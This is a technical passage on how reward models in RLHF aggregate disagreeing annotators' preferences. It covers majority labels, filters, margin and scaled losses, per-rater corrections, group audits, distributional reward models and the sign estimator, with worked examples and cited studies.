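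Keeping only unanimous groups has a stronger effect. All three annotators choose A 21.6% of the time and B 6.4% of the time, so the odds for A among the remaining groups are 1.5 cubed, or 3.4 to 1, and the reward gap is three times the original. For this pair, the filter changes the optimal policy as much as dividing the KL coefficient by three would. It also removes 72% of the groups that judged this pair, compared with 14% for a pair with a 95/5 split. Contested subjects therefore make up a smaller share of the training data, and in a model with shared parameters, training puts less weight on fitting them.

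Majority labels can still help if the disagreement is noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each label had independently had a 72% chance of matching the researchers' choice, the majority would have matched it 81% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that some pairs were harder than others or that annotators shared a view that the researchers did not hold. Removing the workers with the lowest agreement rates did not help.

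For the NVIDIA data sets, three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar answers. They dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. They also excluded pairs with a rounded average of 0 from reward-model training.

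This rule's effect on a 60/40 split depends on how many people judged the pair. Suppose everyone answers 2 or −2. With three annotators, one dissenter makes the answers differ by four points, so only unanimous pairs are kept and the reward gap is 1.22. With four, the rule also keeps pairs that split three to one but deletes the dissenting answer, so the gap is 0.98. With five, at least three answers always match, so the rule amounts to a majority vote and the gap is 0.77. This kind of outlier filter can also delete dissenting answers regardless of how much the dissenters have at stake. If three people answer 1 and two answer −3, it deletes the two strong objections.

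In HelpSteer2-Preference, these steps removed about 30% of the pairs and raised kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, from 0.49 to 0.88. Wang and colleagues see the final figure as evidence of reliable data. But the rule deletes answers that disagree, so kappa would have risen whether those answers were careless or reflected a minority's taste. The raw figure of 0.49 is a better measure of how much the annotators differed.

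### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

If developers replace every win rate with a majority verdict, the pooled fit ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, rather than by their Borda scores in the original choices. This is Copeland's rule. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) defines an option's Copeland score as the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, so the size of each majority makes no difference.

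As with prompts that have one label per pair, this is because every win rate is 1 or 0, so the order depends only on how many contests each response wins. This again assumes that responses are equally common and the penalty on large rewards is small. *Rank Aggregation* (2015) uses the same equivalence between Borda and Copeland scores in a proof about sorting by majority verdicts.

Using majority labels changes the ranking of the three eulogies from the previous section. With raw labels, B came first even though a majority preferred A to each of the others. With majority labels, A comes first because it wins two contests, while B wins one and C wins none. B's unanimous win over C now counts no more than either of A's narrower wins.

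It doesn't take many labels per pair to reach that result.

| Labels for each pair | A's average | B's average | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60.0% | 70.0% | B |
| Majority of three | 64.8% | 67.6% | B |
| Majority of five | 68.3% | 65.9% | A |
| Majority of a very large group | 100% | 50% | A |

A developer who pays for five labels per pair instead of three therefore changes which eulogy gets the highest reward, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

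These are majorities of choices, which may differ from majorities of people. In an earlier example, 70% of annotators slightly preferred A, but they chose so inconsistently that B won 51.9% of the comparisons. With enough labels, B would almost always win the majority vote.

Majority labels can prevent one failure of restricted reward models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) goes through the proof by Ge, Micha and their co-authors, in which a linear reward model trained on ordinary labels fails to return the majority's ranking even though it could represent it. This can't happen when every training label is the true majority verdict. If some set of parameters ranks every pair correctly, multiplying them by a large enough number brings the loss as close to zero as desired, and any ranking that contradicts a majority has a higher loss.

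### Strength of preference

Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the annotator reported the weakest preference, and weighted the rest equally. An annotator who always picks the weakest grade therefore has no influence. If seven people slightly prefer eulogy A and three strongly prefer B, this filter can leave B with unanimous support.

Two other methods bring the stated strength m into the loss. Write Δ for the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The margin loss, which Meta introduced for its Llama 2 model in 2023, and the scaled loss from HelpSteer2-Preference are

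$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\,\log\sigma(\Delta),$$

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Suppose Ana marks draft A as slightly better and Ben marks B as much better. The ordinary loss gives the drafts equal rewards. The scaled loss puts B ahead by log 3, or 1.10, exactly as if Ben had submitted his choice three times. The margin loss puts B ahead by 1, which is half the difference between the two strengths.

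The two losses respond differently if everybody exaggerates. If annotators split 60/40 and all answer "much better", the scaled loss leaves the gap at 0.41 because every weight triples, while the margin loss raises it to 2.32. A developer who uses margins should therefore check whether the instructions or the vendor encourage strong answers.

Wang and colleagues compared the losses by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each one on the same 6,766 pairs. They tested the trained models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is supposed to be better.

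| Starting model | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 91.5% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| The same, after training on helpfulness ratings | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.7% |

A model trained only to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, so it hardly mattered whether the data came as ratings or comparisons. But the two kinds of data contained different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

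The results suggest that stated strength helps predict which answer a benchmark counts as correct. They don't show that Ana and Ben mean the same thing by "much better". In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the scaled loss but stopped using the benchmark, partly because the best models already scored above 95% and partly because some of its correct answers came from GPT-4.

In both NVIDIA data sets, m is the rounded average of the three most similar answers. This limits the influence of one person who exaggerates, but it doesn't correct for a whole workforce that uses the scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators most often gave answers near 2 or −2, while the combined answers from Translated's annotators clustered around 0. Scale AI may have trained people to give stronger judgements, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier and produced more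 similar responses. In either case, a typical pair from Scale AI has more weight in the scaled loss.

### Scores from 0 to 100

Scores on a long scale give annotators even more control over their own weight. Suppose three people give eulogy A 55 points and B 50, while a fourth gives A 20 and B 90. B's average is almost 14 points higher. If the fourth person had held the same opinion but scored B only 7 points above A instead of 70, A would have come first.

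Some people also give higher scores than others. Adding 20 points to all of someone's scores doesn't change the comparison if that person scores both responses. If a different person scores each response, the one scored by the more generous person gains an advantage. Developers can avoid both problems by recording only which response scored higher. But if they then discard pairs whose scores differ by less than ten points, they remove the votes of the three people who prefer A.

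Raj tested a correction for these habits, called per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage or PEBS. It starts with an ordinary pooled reward model, which Raj trained on PRISM preferences, and then fits a line for each annotator j:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_j\, r + \beta_j + \text{error}.$$

The offset β_j describes how generous the annotator is, and the slope α_j is how many points they add for each unit of reward. A line fitted to a handful of scores is unreliable, so PEBS moves each slope and offset towards the population average. An annotator's own estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between annotators and V is the sampling variance of that estimate. People with few ratings have a large V, so their estimates end up closer to the average.

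Raj predicted held-out scores for 1,394 PRISM participants. With one line for everybody, the typical error (the root mean square) was 25.5 points out of 100. Separate lines without shrinkage reduced it to 23.7, and PEBS reduced it to 23.3, 8.6% lower than with the single line. Most of the gain came from correcting the offsets, which reflect each person's generosity. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. But an annotator's offset cancels out when the same person scores both responses, and only the slope changes how much that person can move an average.

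PEBS predicts each annotator's scores better, but it does not change the pooled reward model or anyone's influence over it. It also doesn't change which of two responses an annotator is predicted to prefer, since a line with a positive slope preserves the order of the rewards. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without it. To change people's weight, a developer would have to correct the scores and train a new reward model on them. Dividing each person's score differences by their slope would correct the scores, but it assumes that people who use the whole scale do so out of habit, not because they care more. The slopes in PRISM differed by far more than rating noise could explain, which shows that the differences are stable but not what causes them.

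The correction also worked unevenly. It reduced the error by 9.7% on the PluriHarms ratings. On HelpSteer2 coherence ratings, it reduced the error by 42% with one base model but greatly increased it with two others. Raj found that PEBS needed at least five ratings per person to beat the single line. On PRISM, it made predictions worse for 28% of participants. Shrinkage has the most effect on people with few ratings, so if a minority group contributes little data, PEBS will tend to treat its members like the average annotator. Raj recommends checking minority annotators' results separately when unusual raters matter to the decision.

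## How to check whose judgements a trained reward model follows

A developer can work out each annotator's weight from the training records, but those weights do not show how the trained model ranks new responses. The same parameters must fit everyone's labels, and the model may have learnt to recognise something other than what people liked. To find out whose judgements the model follows, the developer has to test it on choices that were not in its training data, then change the data and retrain it. For this, every label needs an annotator identifier, although the reward model never receives it.

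| Step | Check | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure accuracy on held-out labels, by person and by group | A group with low accuracy chooses less consistently, or has preferences the model does not follow |
| 2 | Compare reward gaps with the split on contested pairs | If the gaps are too large, the majority counts for more than its share |
| 3 | Refit with equal weight per person | If many rankings change, prolific annotators had decided them |
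| 4 | Refit without one group | If little changes, the group agrees with the others or has little influence |
| 5 | Change the candidate responses | If old responses change order, no single Bradley-Terry reward fits everybody |
| 6 | Train on simulated people with known utilities | If the order is wrong, the pipeline itself produces the error |

### Accuracy by person and by group

Accuracy here is the share of held-out comparisons in which the annotator chose the response with the higher reward. Suppose a developer had 100 annotators, 80 of them under 50 and 20 aged 50 or over. The older annotators worked fewer hours and supplied only 10% of the training labels. The developer held out 20 labels from each annotator, on prompts that do not occur in the training data.

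Twenty labels are too few to measure a model's accuracy for one person precisely. If the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 0.10, so a 95% interval extends roughly 20 points either way. Even if the model were exactly 70% accurate for everybody, about five of the 100 people would score 50% or lower by chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 84 labels per person, so accuracy is easier to measure for groups.

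| Group | People | Accuracy | Standard deviation between people | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 80 | 70% | 13 points | 1.5 points |
| 50 and over | 20 | 62% | 15 points | 3.4 points |

The last column is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. The 8-point gap has a standard error of 3.7, which gives a 95% interval from about 1 to 15. Treating all 2,000 labels as independent would give an interval from 3 to 13, which is too narrow because 20 labels from one person all reflect that person's tastes.

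A bootstrap gives similar intervals without a formula. The developer draws people at random with replacement, recalculates the gap and repeats this thousands of times. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, use 10,000 bootstrap resamples to test reward models for social bias, and they keep test items that share a sentence template together. An audit should likewise keep each person's labels together. It should also fix the groups in advance. With twelve independent characteristics and no real differences, there is a 46% chance that at least one gap will look significant at the 5% level.

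A real gap can still come from noise, so the developer should show some pairs to the same people twice. If both groups repeat their own choices equally often, carelessness is unlikely to explain the older group's 62%.

Whether the test holds out labels or whole people also matters, because in some data sets annotators write their own prompts, and a model can learn to recognise a person's topics and phrasing. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used two data sets, PRISM and Community Alignment, which Meta released in 2025. For each, they trained the same kind of reward model 25 times on different samples of people, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 models and absent for five. On Community Alignment, accuracy dropped sharply on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. These people did not differ from the rest in their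 English or their topics, but almost all of them came from a second round of recruitment, which Meta had run to include more people with less education. The study cannot fully separate education from other differences in that round, so an audit should compare recruitment batches as well as demographic groups.

### Contested pairs

To check whether a reward model exaggerates a majority, the developer needs pairs of responses that many people judged. The developer can then compare the share of people who preferred one response with the share the model predicts, σ(reward gap). Accuracy doesn't measure this, because a model that gives the higher reward to the response that 60% of people preferred gets the same score whether it predicts 60% support or 99%.

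The developer should sort these pairs by the response the model favours. Sorting by the annotators' majority overstates how much people agree, which can make the model look underconfident. When ten people judge a pair on which the population is evenly divided, the larger side has 62% of the labels on average, by chance alone. Suppose that in 40 pairs with ten labels each, the model predicts 80% support for its favourite, but only 63% of the labels favour it. If the share varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about 3 points, so chance does not explain the difference. With equal starting probabilities and λ = 0.5, the policy would write the favourite 94% of the time, compared with 74% if the reward had matched the labels. The developer should first check whether majority labels or filters caused the difference.

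Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, turn this comparison into a formal criterion, the average squared difference between predicted and true shares. They point out that the estimate is biased when few people judge each pair. Write p for the true share, p̂ for the share among n labels and q for the prediction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-\hat p)^2\big] = (q-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

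If 60% of people prefer one response in a pair (p = 0.6) and five people label it, a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of 0.048 from sampling alone, while predicting 0.8 adds only 0.04. Subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) for each pair, where p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of labels, removes this bias. The Community Alignment dataset is a useful source of test pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 2,500 of its sets of responses were each judged by at least ten people.

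Halpern, Procaccia and their co-authors apply the criterion to a small set of reward models, where the share of models that favour a response should match the share of people who do. Their sets had a lower error than the best possible single reward. But they count only which response a single reward ranks higher, so its prediction is always 0 or 1. If people split 60/40 on a pair, its error on that pair is at least 0.16. A Bradley-Terry model that predicts 60% would have a much lower error there.

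Trained models rarely make such predictions on new pairs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested each on 500 held-out pairs. The models favoured one response about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every label instead of the majority label did not solve this. On MultiPref, it made the model less confident even when annotators agreed, lowering the average predicted probability for the chosen response on those pairs from 79% to 67%.

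They also tested whether a small reward gap could identify the disputed pairs. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49. This is consistent with the earlier result that a pooled fit reproduces the split on a pair, because that result assumes many labels for the pair itself. Here the model had to infer from the text of a new pair that people would disagree.

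Such a test must use the split in people's judgements as its reference. The usual measure of calibration compares a model's confidence with its accuracy against the majority label. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a paper on cyberbullying classifiers, reports the objection that the majority label is not a valid reference point when people disagree.

### Refits with different weights

The next check is to retrain the model with equal total weight for each person and count the test pairs that change order. Some pairs change order in any new run, so the count needs a baseline from retraining on the same data with a new random seed. The refit that leaves out a group also needs a second baseline, from a refit that leaves out an equal number of labels from other people. Suppose the example gives these results.

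| Refit | Pairs that change order | Accuracy, under 50 | Accuracy, 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, new seed | 4% | 70% | 62% |
| Equal weight per person | 7% | 69% | 65% |
| Without the 20 older people | 8% | 70% | 59% |
| Without nine younger people, with as many labels | 5% | 70% | 62% |

Equal weights halve the accuracy gap, from 8 points to 4, so the older people's low label count probably explains part of it. Both models are tested on the same 400 labels, so the uncertainty in this improvement depends on the predictions that changed, not on the standard error of 3.4 points. If 28 predictions changed, 20 for the better and 8 for the worse, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time by chance. This evidence is suggestive but weak, and weaker still if the gains come from two or three people.

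Leaving out the older group's labels lowers the model's accuracy for that group by 3 points and changes more rankings than leaving out as many labels from younger people, so the older group's labels had some influence of their own. If nothing had changed, the developer would have needed the first check, which measures accuracy for the group, to interpret the result. The group agrees with the others if accuracy is high, but if it is low, the model is following the others instead. Training a separate model on the group's own labels can then show whether its preferences are predictable at all.

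Retraining a large network many times takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues show that if the features of each response stay fixed, fitting the reward model is just a logistic regression on the differences between features, which a developer can repeat hundreds of times. This shortcut can understate a group's influence if the network learnt its features from everybody's labels, because those features still reflect the group's labels after the developer removes the labels from the regression.

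### New candidates and simulated people

A model can look equally accurate for two groups because the test contains no responses they would disagree about. Zhang, Milli and their co-authors surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among responses written to express different values, and had 21 language models answer the same 60 prompts. When they sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a response with traditional values, such as religious ones, and 30% contained one that put economic and physical security before personal autonomy. Asking a single model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. GPT-4o classified the values, with 80–91% accuracy on responses whose values were known.

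The developer should therefore generate some varied responses, ask the same annotators to judge them, and measure accuracy by group again. If a gap in accuracy between groups appears only on the new pairs, it could not be seen with the original responses. The developer can also refit the model after making some kinds of response rarer or more common in the training data. If one Bradley-Terry reward described everybody's choices, this change would not affect how the model ranks the remaining responses, apart from sampling error.

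The source of the responses can also distort test results. PRISM contains responses from 21 language models, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models relied heavily on which language model had written a response. Comparing two responses from the same language model removes that clue.

None of these tests involves a known average utility, so the last step is to simulate annotators whose utilities the developer chooses. The developer keeps the real prompts, responses and label counts but replaces each choice with a simulated one. In the example, suppose every older person prefers shorter responses by 2 units of utility, and every younger person prefers longer ones by 0.2. With η = 1 and equally many labels from everybody, the numbers match those in the Pell Grant example, so shorter responses rank first in both average utility and the pooled fit. With the real label counts,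 in which older people supply only 10%, longer responses win 50.7% of comparisons and rank first in the pooled fit. The developer can then add majority labels, filters or a higher η to the simulation, one at a time, to find out which of them reverses the order. The main weakness of this test is that simulated people follow the developer's formula exactly, and real annotators may not.

### Learning a spread of utilities

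Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for disagreement without annotator identifiers. The model gives each response y a mean utility μ(y) and a spread s(y), instead of one number. Each comparison is treated as a draw from both responses' distributions, and the higher draw wins. If the annotator chose A over B, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(A)-\mu(B)}{\sqrt{s(A)^2+s(B)^2}}\right),$$

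where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With means that differ by 1, A wins 92% of the time if both spreads are 0.5, but only 64% if both are 2. A second version of the method replaces the normal curve with a probability for each of several evenly spaced utility values.

Comparisons can reveal how much annotators disagree about a response, because a divisive response's win rate depends less on the quality of what it is compared with. A joke that half the annotators love and half hate will fairly often lose to a poor eulogy and fairly often beat a good one, whereas a response that everybody finds average would lose to nearly all good responses and beat nearly all poor ones.

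A single figure summarises how much of the variation in utility depends on the response itself:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}.$$

A value of 1 means that hidden context has no effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, the data from Anthropic's early assistant, in which annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness.

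| Training data | r², normal version | r², version with fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, the figure was lowest when the model had no information about which standard the annotator had used. Penalising responses with a wide spread also made unsafe answers less likely to win, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary requests.

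Because the columns differ so much, r² is useful only for comparing data sets under the same version of the method. It also does not show which responses people disagree about. In the simulation from the section on ranking, where people disagree about only a fifth of the responses, the true utilities give an r² of 0.34. Hidden context also includes a single person's inconsistency, so r² may be low because people have different tastes or because annotators were tired.

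*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies another limit. Comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the means or spreads, because doubling them all leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The doubling cancels out in r², but spreads from two models can't be compared directly. The paper's solution is to ask whether each response clears a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at 1 and 2, and a response clears them 84% and 50% of the time, its mean must be 2 and its spread 1. In the paper's experiments, however, other reward models or language models supplied the answers, so the spread partly depends on those models' judgements.

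In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 2023 method identified real disagreements only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2. It also predicted individual choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model. Their own version, which also learns from ties and the stated strength of preference, reached 0.62 and 0.58 and matched the ordinary model's accuracy. A model of the full distribution of 1–5 scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are high enough to help choose which pairs to read first, but too low to label any one pair as contested. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows the predicted distribution to have several peaks. On the HelpSteer2 disagreements, its predictions had separate peaks more often as annotators' ratings diverged.

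### Models from elsewhere

Someone who downloads a reward model usually has no record of whose judgements it was trained on, but can still compare its rewards with the answers of people outside the training data. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open models on the PRISM dataset and on 493 US opinion survey questions with answers from 60 demographic groups. She converted each model's rewards for the possible answers into probabilities and scored how closely these matched each group's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For PRISM respondents as a whole, the closest model scored 0.930 and the furthest 0.732.

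Those scores partly depend on the size of the rewards. Multiplying all of a model's rewards by ten pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks the answers. The order of the groups is more informative. It was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. The order might also partly reflect how evenly each group's answers are spread, since a model with small reward gaps will match a divided group more closely. Prompts that told the model to answer as a member of a given group had little effect.

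Elle's result on education is the opposite of Verhoeven and colleagues', but one study compared older models (mostly tested in 2024) with survey opinions, while the other predicted choices between chatbot responses. A finding about a group in one data set is therefore a poor guide to that group in another.

Averages over topics can mislead as well. Ghazaryan and Dönmez evaluated 27 reward models and found that leading ones tended to prefer text that contradicts stereotypes about race and religion, but to prefer text that repeats stereotypes about gender and professions. These tendencies cancelled out, so the average bias was near zero. Results also depended on the prompt's wording. On one set of everyday moral judgements, a model's accuracy rose from 39% to nearly 100% when the prompt explained what to look for, so an auditor should use prompts like those the model will be given in training.

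### What accuracy leaves out

The model's accuracy averages 62% for the older group but varies widely among its members. After subtracting the variation that 20 labels would produce by chance, the standard deviation of its true accuracy across members is about 11 points. If these accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the model probably ranks responses contrary to the preferences of two or three of the 20 members more than half the time, but the audit data are insufficient to identify them. Dividing people into smaller groups would not fully solve this, because people who match on every recorded characteristic can still disagree sharply.

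Correct shares on contested pairs also don't show who loses. If 40% of annotators lose on each of two pairs, they may be the same people both times or largely different people. Halpern, Procaccia and their co-authors note that infinitely many populations fit the same shares once annotator identifiers are removed. A developer who has kept the identifiers can count how often each person loses.

Accuracy also counts every error equally. If the model is wrong about eight of Ben's 20 choices, the errors could all concern bullet points, or one could concern the eulogy with the cruel joke. Weighting errors by stated strength of preference would help somewhat, if people use the scale in the same way. Verhoeven and colleagues' results on PRISM suggest this is worth trying. A stronger stated preference made the model much more likely to fit a pair it had trained on, but made little difference on unseen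 pairs except at the extremes. A model can learn the strong preferences in its training data almost perfectly and still be no better at predicting which new answer someone would hate.

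## What single comparisons cannot reveal, and what to collect or assume instead

A reward model can predict every win rate exactly and still rank responses contrary to their average utility, because very different populations can produce the same win rates. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer eulogy A by 0.8 and 30% prefer eulogy B by 2.81, all with η = 1. The larger group chooses A 69.0% of the time and the smaller group 5.7% of the time, so A's overall win rate is 50%, although its average utility is 0.28 lower than B's. If all the annotators were indifferent, A's win rate would also be 50%, but the two eulogies would have the same average utility. If instead 70% preferred B by 0.8 and 30% preferred A by 2.81, A's win rate would still be 50%, but its average utility would be 0.28 higher than B's.

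### How far the impossibility extends

A method that uses only anonymous choices gets the same data from all three populations, so it has to rank the drafts the same way in each. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assumed that people always choose the response they value more, and showed that every such method, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair, puts some population's average utilities in the wrong order. Choices made this way don't show how strongly anyone feels, as in the Pell Grant example.

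Noisy choices carry some information about strength of preference, but not enough. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the result to any continuous curve that links utility differences to choice probabilities, as long as there are at least two responses and two types of user. Halpern and colleagues note one exception, which is that pooled choices preserve average utility if the curve is a straight line. The two statements are compatible if utilities can be arbitrarily large, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and so the curve cannot keep rising in a straight line.

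The theorems show that each method fails for some population, but not how often real data mislead. They also allow utilities to vary in any way across responses. If utility is instead a weighted sum of known features, as in the example of warmth and brevity, anonymous comparisons can reveal the average weights, provided the data include pairs that differ only slightly, where the logistic curve is almost straight. Aouad and colleagues credit this result to earlier work in econometrics, which gave no practical way to compute those averages.

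Relying on such pairs alone would be expensive. If every annotator's preference between the two drafts were a tenth as strong, A's win rate in the divided population would fall from 50% to 49.3%, correctly favouring B. A developer would need about 20,000 labels to distinguish that from an even split, and annotators would have to respond to differences they can barely see.

### Assuming that utilities are symmetric

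The cheapest remedy is an assumption that needs no new data. Aouad and colleagues assume that utilities are symmetric around their average, so that for everyone who leans further towards A than the average person does, someone else leans equally far the other way. If the average difference is zero, these two people have opposite preferences of equal strength. Their chances of choosing A add up to 1, and the win rate is exactly 50%. Raising everybody's utility for A by the same amount raises everybody's chance of choosing it. A therefore wins more than half the comparisons exactly when it has the higher average utility:

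$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i\Big) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(p - \frac{1}{2}\Big).$$

Their method, the sign estimator, looks for the rewards that agree with as many choices as possible. If Y is 1 when the annotator chose A and 0 when the annotator chose B, it solves

$$\max_r\; \mathbb{E}\big[(2Y-1)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)\big].$$

With only two responses, the sign estimator and the ordinary fit both rank first whichever response wins more than half the time. The methods differ when responses share features. In the earlier example, Ana's vector for warmth and brevity was (2, −1) and Ben's was (0, 1). These are symmetric around their average, (1, 0), so brevity should not affect the reward. The table compares a warmer response with a cooler one.

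| Lead in warmth | Lead in brevity | Ana's d | Ben's d | Win rate | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 57.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 3 | −2 | 53.6% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −3 | 4 | −3 | 51.5% | 0.5 |

The warmer response wins every time, but by more when it is also shorter. Minimizing the logistic loss means fitting the size of each win rate, so it gives brevity some weight. The fitted vector, proportional to (1, 0.23), ranks the warmer response lower in the last row. The sign estimator uses only whether each win rate is above or below 50%, and with enough data it recovers (1, 0).

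The sign estimator needs more data and more careful training. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for estimators with a square-root rate. Because it counts agreements, its loss is a series of flat steps, with no slope for ordinary gradient-based training to use. Aouad and colleagues replace the steps with a smooth curve that they make steeper as training proceeds. Substituting a convex loss, the usual shortcut, would bring back the logistic fit and its bias.

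In a simulation with 200 digital twins and 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the fitted vector and the true average was about 63° with the ordinary fit and 41° with the sign estimator. The two fits disagreed with average utility on only about 12% and 8% of pairs, whereas those angles would imply 35% and 23% if the responses differed equally in every direction. Much of the remaining error must therefore concern features on which real responses rarely differ. The twins' utilities did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the sign estimator tolerates at least some departure from it.

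The sign estimator does not account for a minority with much more at stake. In the divided population, the average annotator prefers B by 0.28, but 70% of annotators are a little above that average and 30% are far below it. The sign estimator finds an even split, and a slightly larger majority for A would make it choose A. In Aouad and colleagues' example of a 70% majority, the sign estimator would favour the majority's option, as the ordinary fit does, however much the other 30% lose.

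The assumption as worded is also too weak for the proof. It states that people's utilities for each response are symmetric, but the proof requires symmetry in the difference between two responses, which does not follow. Suppose three equal groups depart from the average utilities of A and B by (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 1). The departures for each response are −1, 0 and 1, which is symmetric, but the differences (A minus B) are 1, 1 and −2, which is not. If B's average utility is 0.1 higher, A still wins 51.0% of the comparisons. In the version with features, the assumption applies to each person's whole vector, which rules this case out.

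Symmetry is most plausible when tastes vary in both directions around a middle, as they might for answer length, and least plausible when a few people badly need something that the rest find mildly irritating, such as information about the Pell Grant. A developer cannot tell which case applies from the win rate on a pair, because all three populations in the opening example have the same win rate.

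### Repeated labels from one person

Several labels from the same person can distinguish those populations. The table assumes that each annotator judges the pair of eulogies up to three times without remembering earlier answers.

| Population | Average difference | Same choice twice | A three times | B three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 70% prefer A by 0.8, 30% prefer B by 2.81 | −0.28 | 67% | 23.0% | 27.3% |
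| 70% prefer B by 0.8, 30% prefer A by 2.81 | 0.28 | 67% | 27.3% | 23.0% |

Two labels per person show that people disagree, but not which side feels more strongly. Three labels do show this, because the strongly affected minority chooses the same draft almost every time. The difference between 23.0% and 27.3% is so small that a developer would need about 1,000 people to detect it on a single pair. Repeated labels also measure d_i, which still includes decisiveness, so they cannot separate strong feelings from consistent choices.

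Shirali and colleagues use two labels per person to correct the training of the policy. If g is the average of the d_i and V is their variance, then

$$p \approx \sigma(g) + \frac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(g)\,V.$$

The ordinary fit leaves out the second term. Disagreement usually pulls the win rate towards 50%, so a given win rate implies a larger average difference when V is large. At a win rate of 60%, for example, the ordinary fit gives an average difference of 0.41, but the corrected value with V = 2 is 0.74.

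Shirali and colleagues also prove that anonymous labels cannot supply V for the methods that developers normally use. The variance of people's choice probabilities is the chance that the same person chooses A twice, minus p², and dividing that variance by σ′(g)² gives an estimate of V. Nobody has to judge the same pair twice, because a model trained on any two comparisons by the same person can predict the result for identical pairs. In the divided population, however, even perfect predictions would give an estimate of 1.4, about half the true V of 2.7, because the logistic curve compresses strong preferences.

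The correction also has a limit on any single pair. If s = σ(g) − 1/2, the formula becomes

$$p - \frac{1}{2} = s\left(1 - \frac{V}{4} + V s^2\right).$$

When V is below 4, the bracket is positive, so g has the same sign as the lead in the win rate, and the correction can enlarge a gap but cannot reverse it. It can still change the order of many responses because it enlarges some gaps more than others. Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a synthetic setting, not on a language model. The setting had 40 responses per prompt and three equally common types of user. Direct preference optimization favoured responses in the middle, while average utility favoured two groups of responses on either side. The corrected method already favoured those two groups at the strength the theory recommends.

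### One label from every type

A developer who can identify the types of user, and get a label from each type on every pair, can recover average utility exactly in principle. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all types agree. If type k has utility difference d_k and the types are equally common, the odds among unanimous labels are

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})} = \prod_k \frac{\sigma(d_k)}{\sigma(-d_k)} = \exp\Big(\sum_k d_k\Big).$$

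The logarithm of these odds is the sum of the utility differences, which has the same sign as the average. Keeping unanimous groups of randomly drawn annotators, as some developers do when they clean data, lacks this property. In the divided population, it would leave the split at 50/50. A fixed panel with seven members from the larger group and three from the smaller would favour B by 17 to 1 when it agreed, but it would agree only about once in 4,100 attempts.

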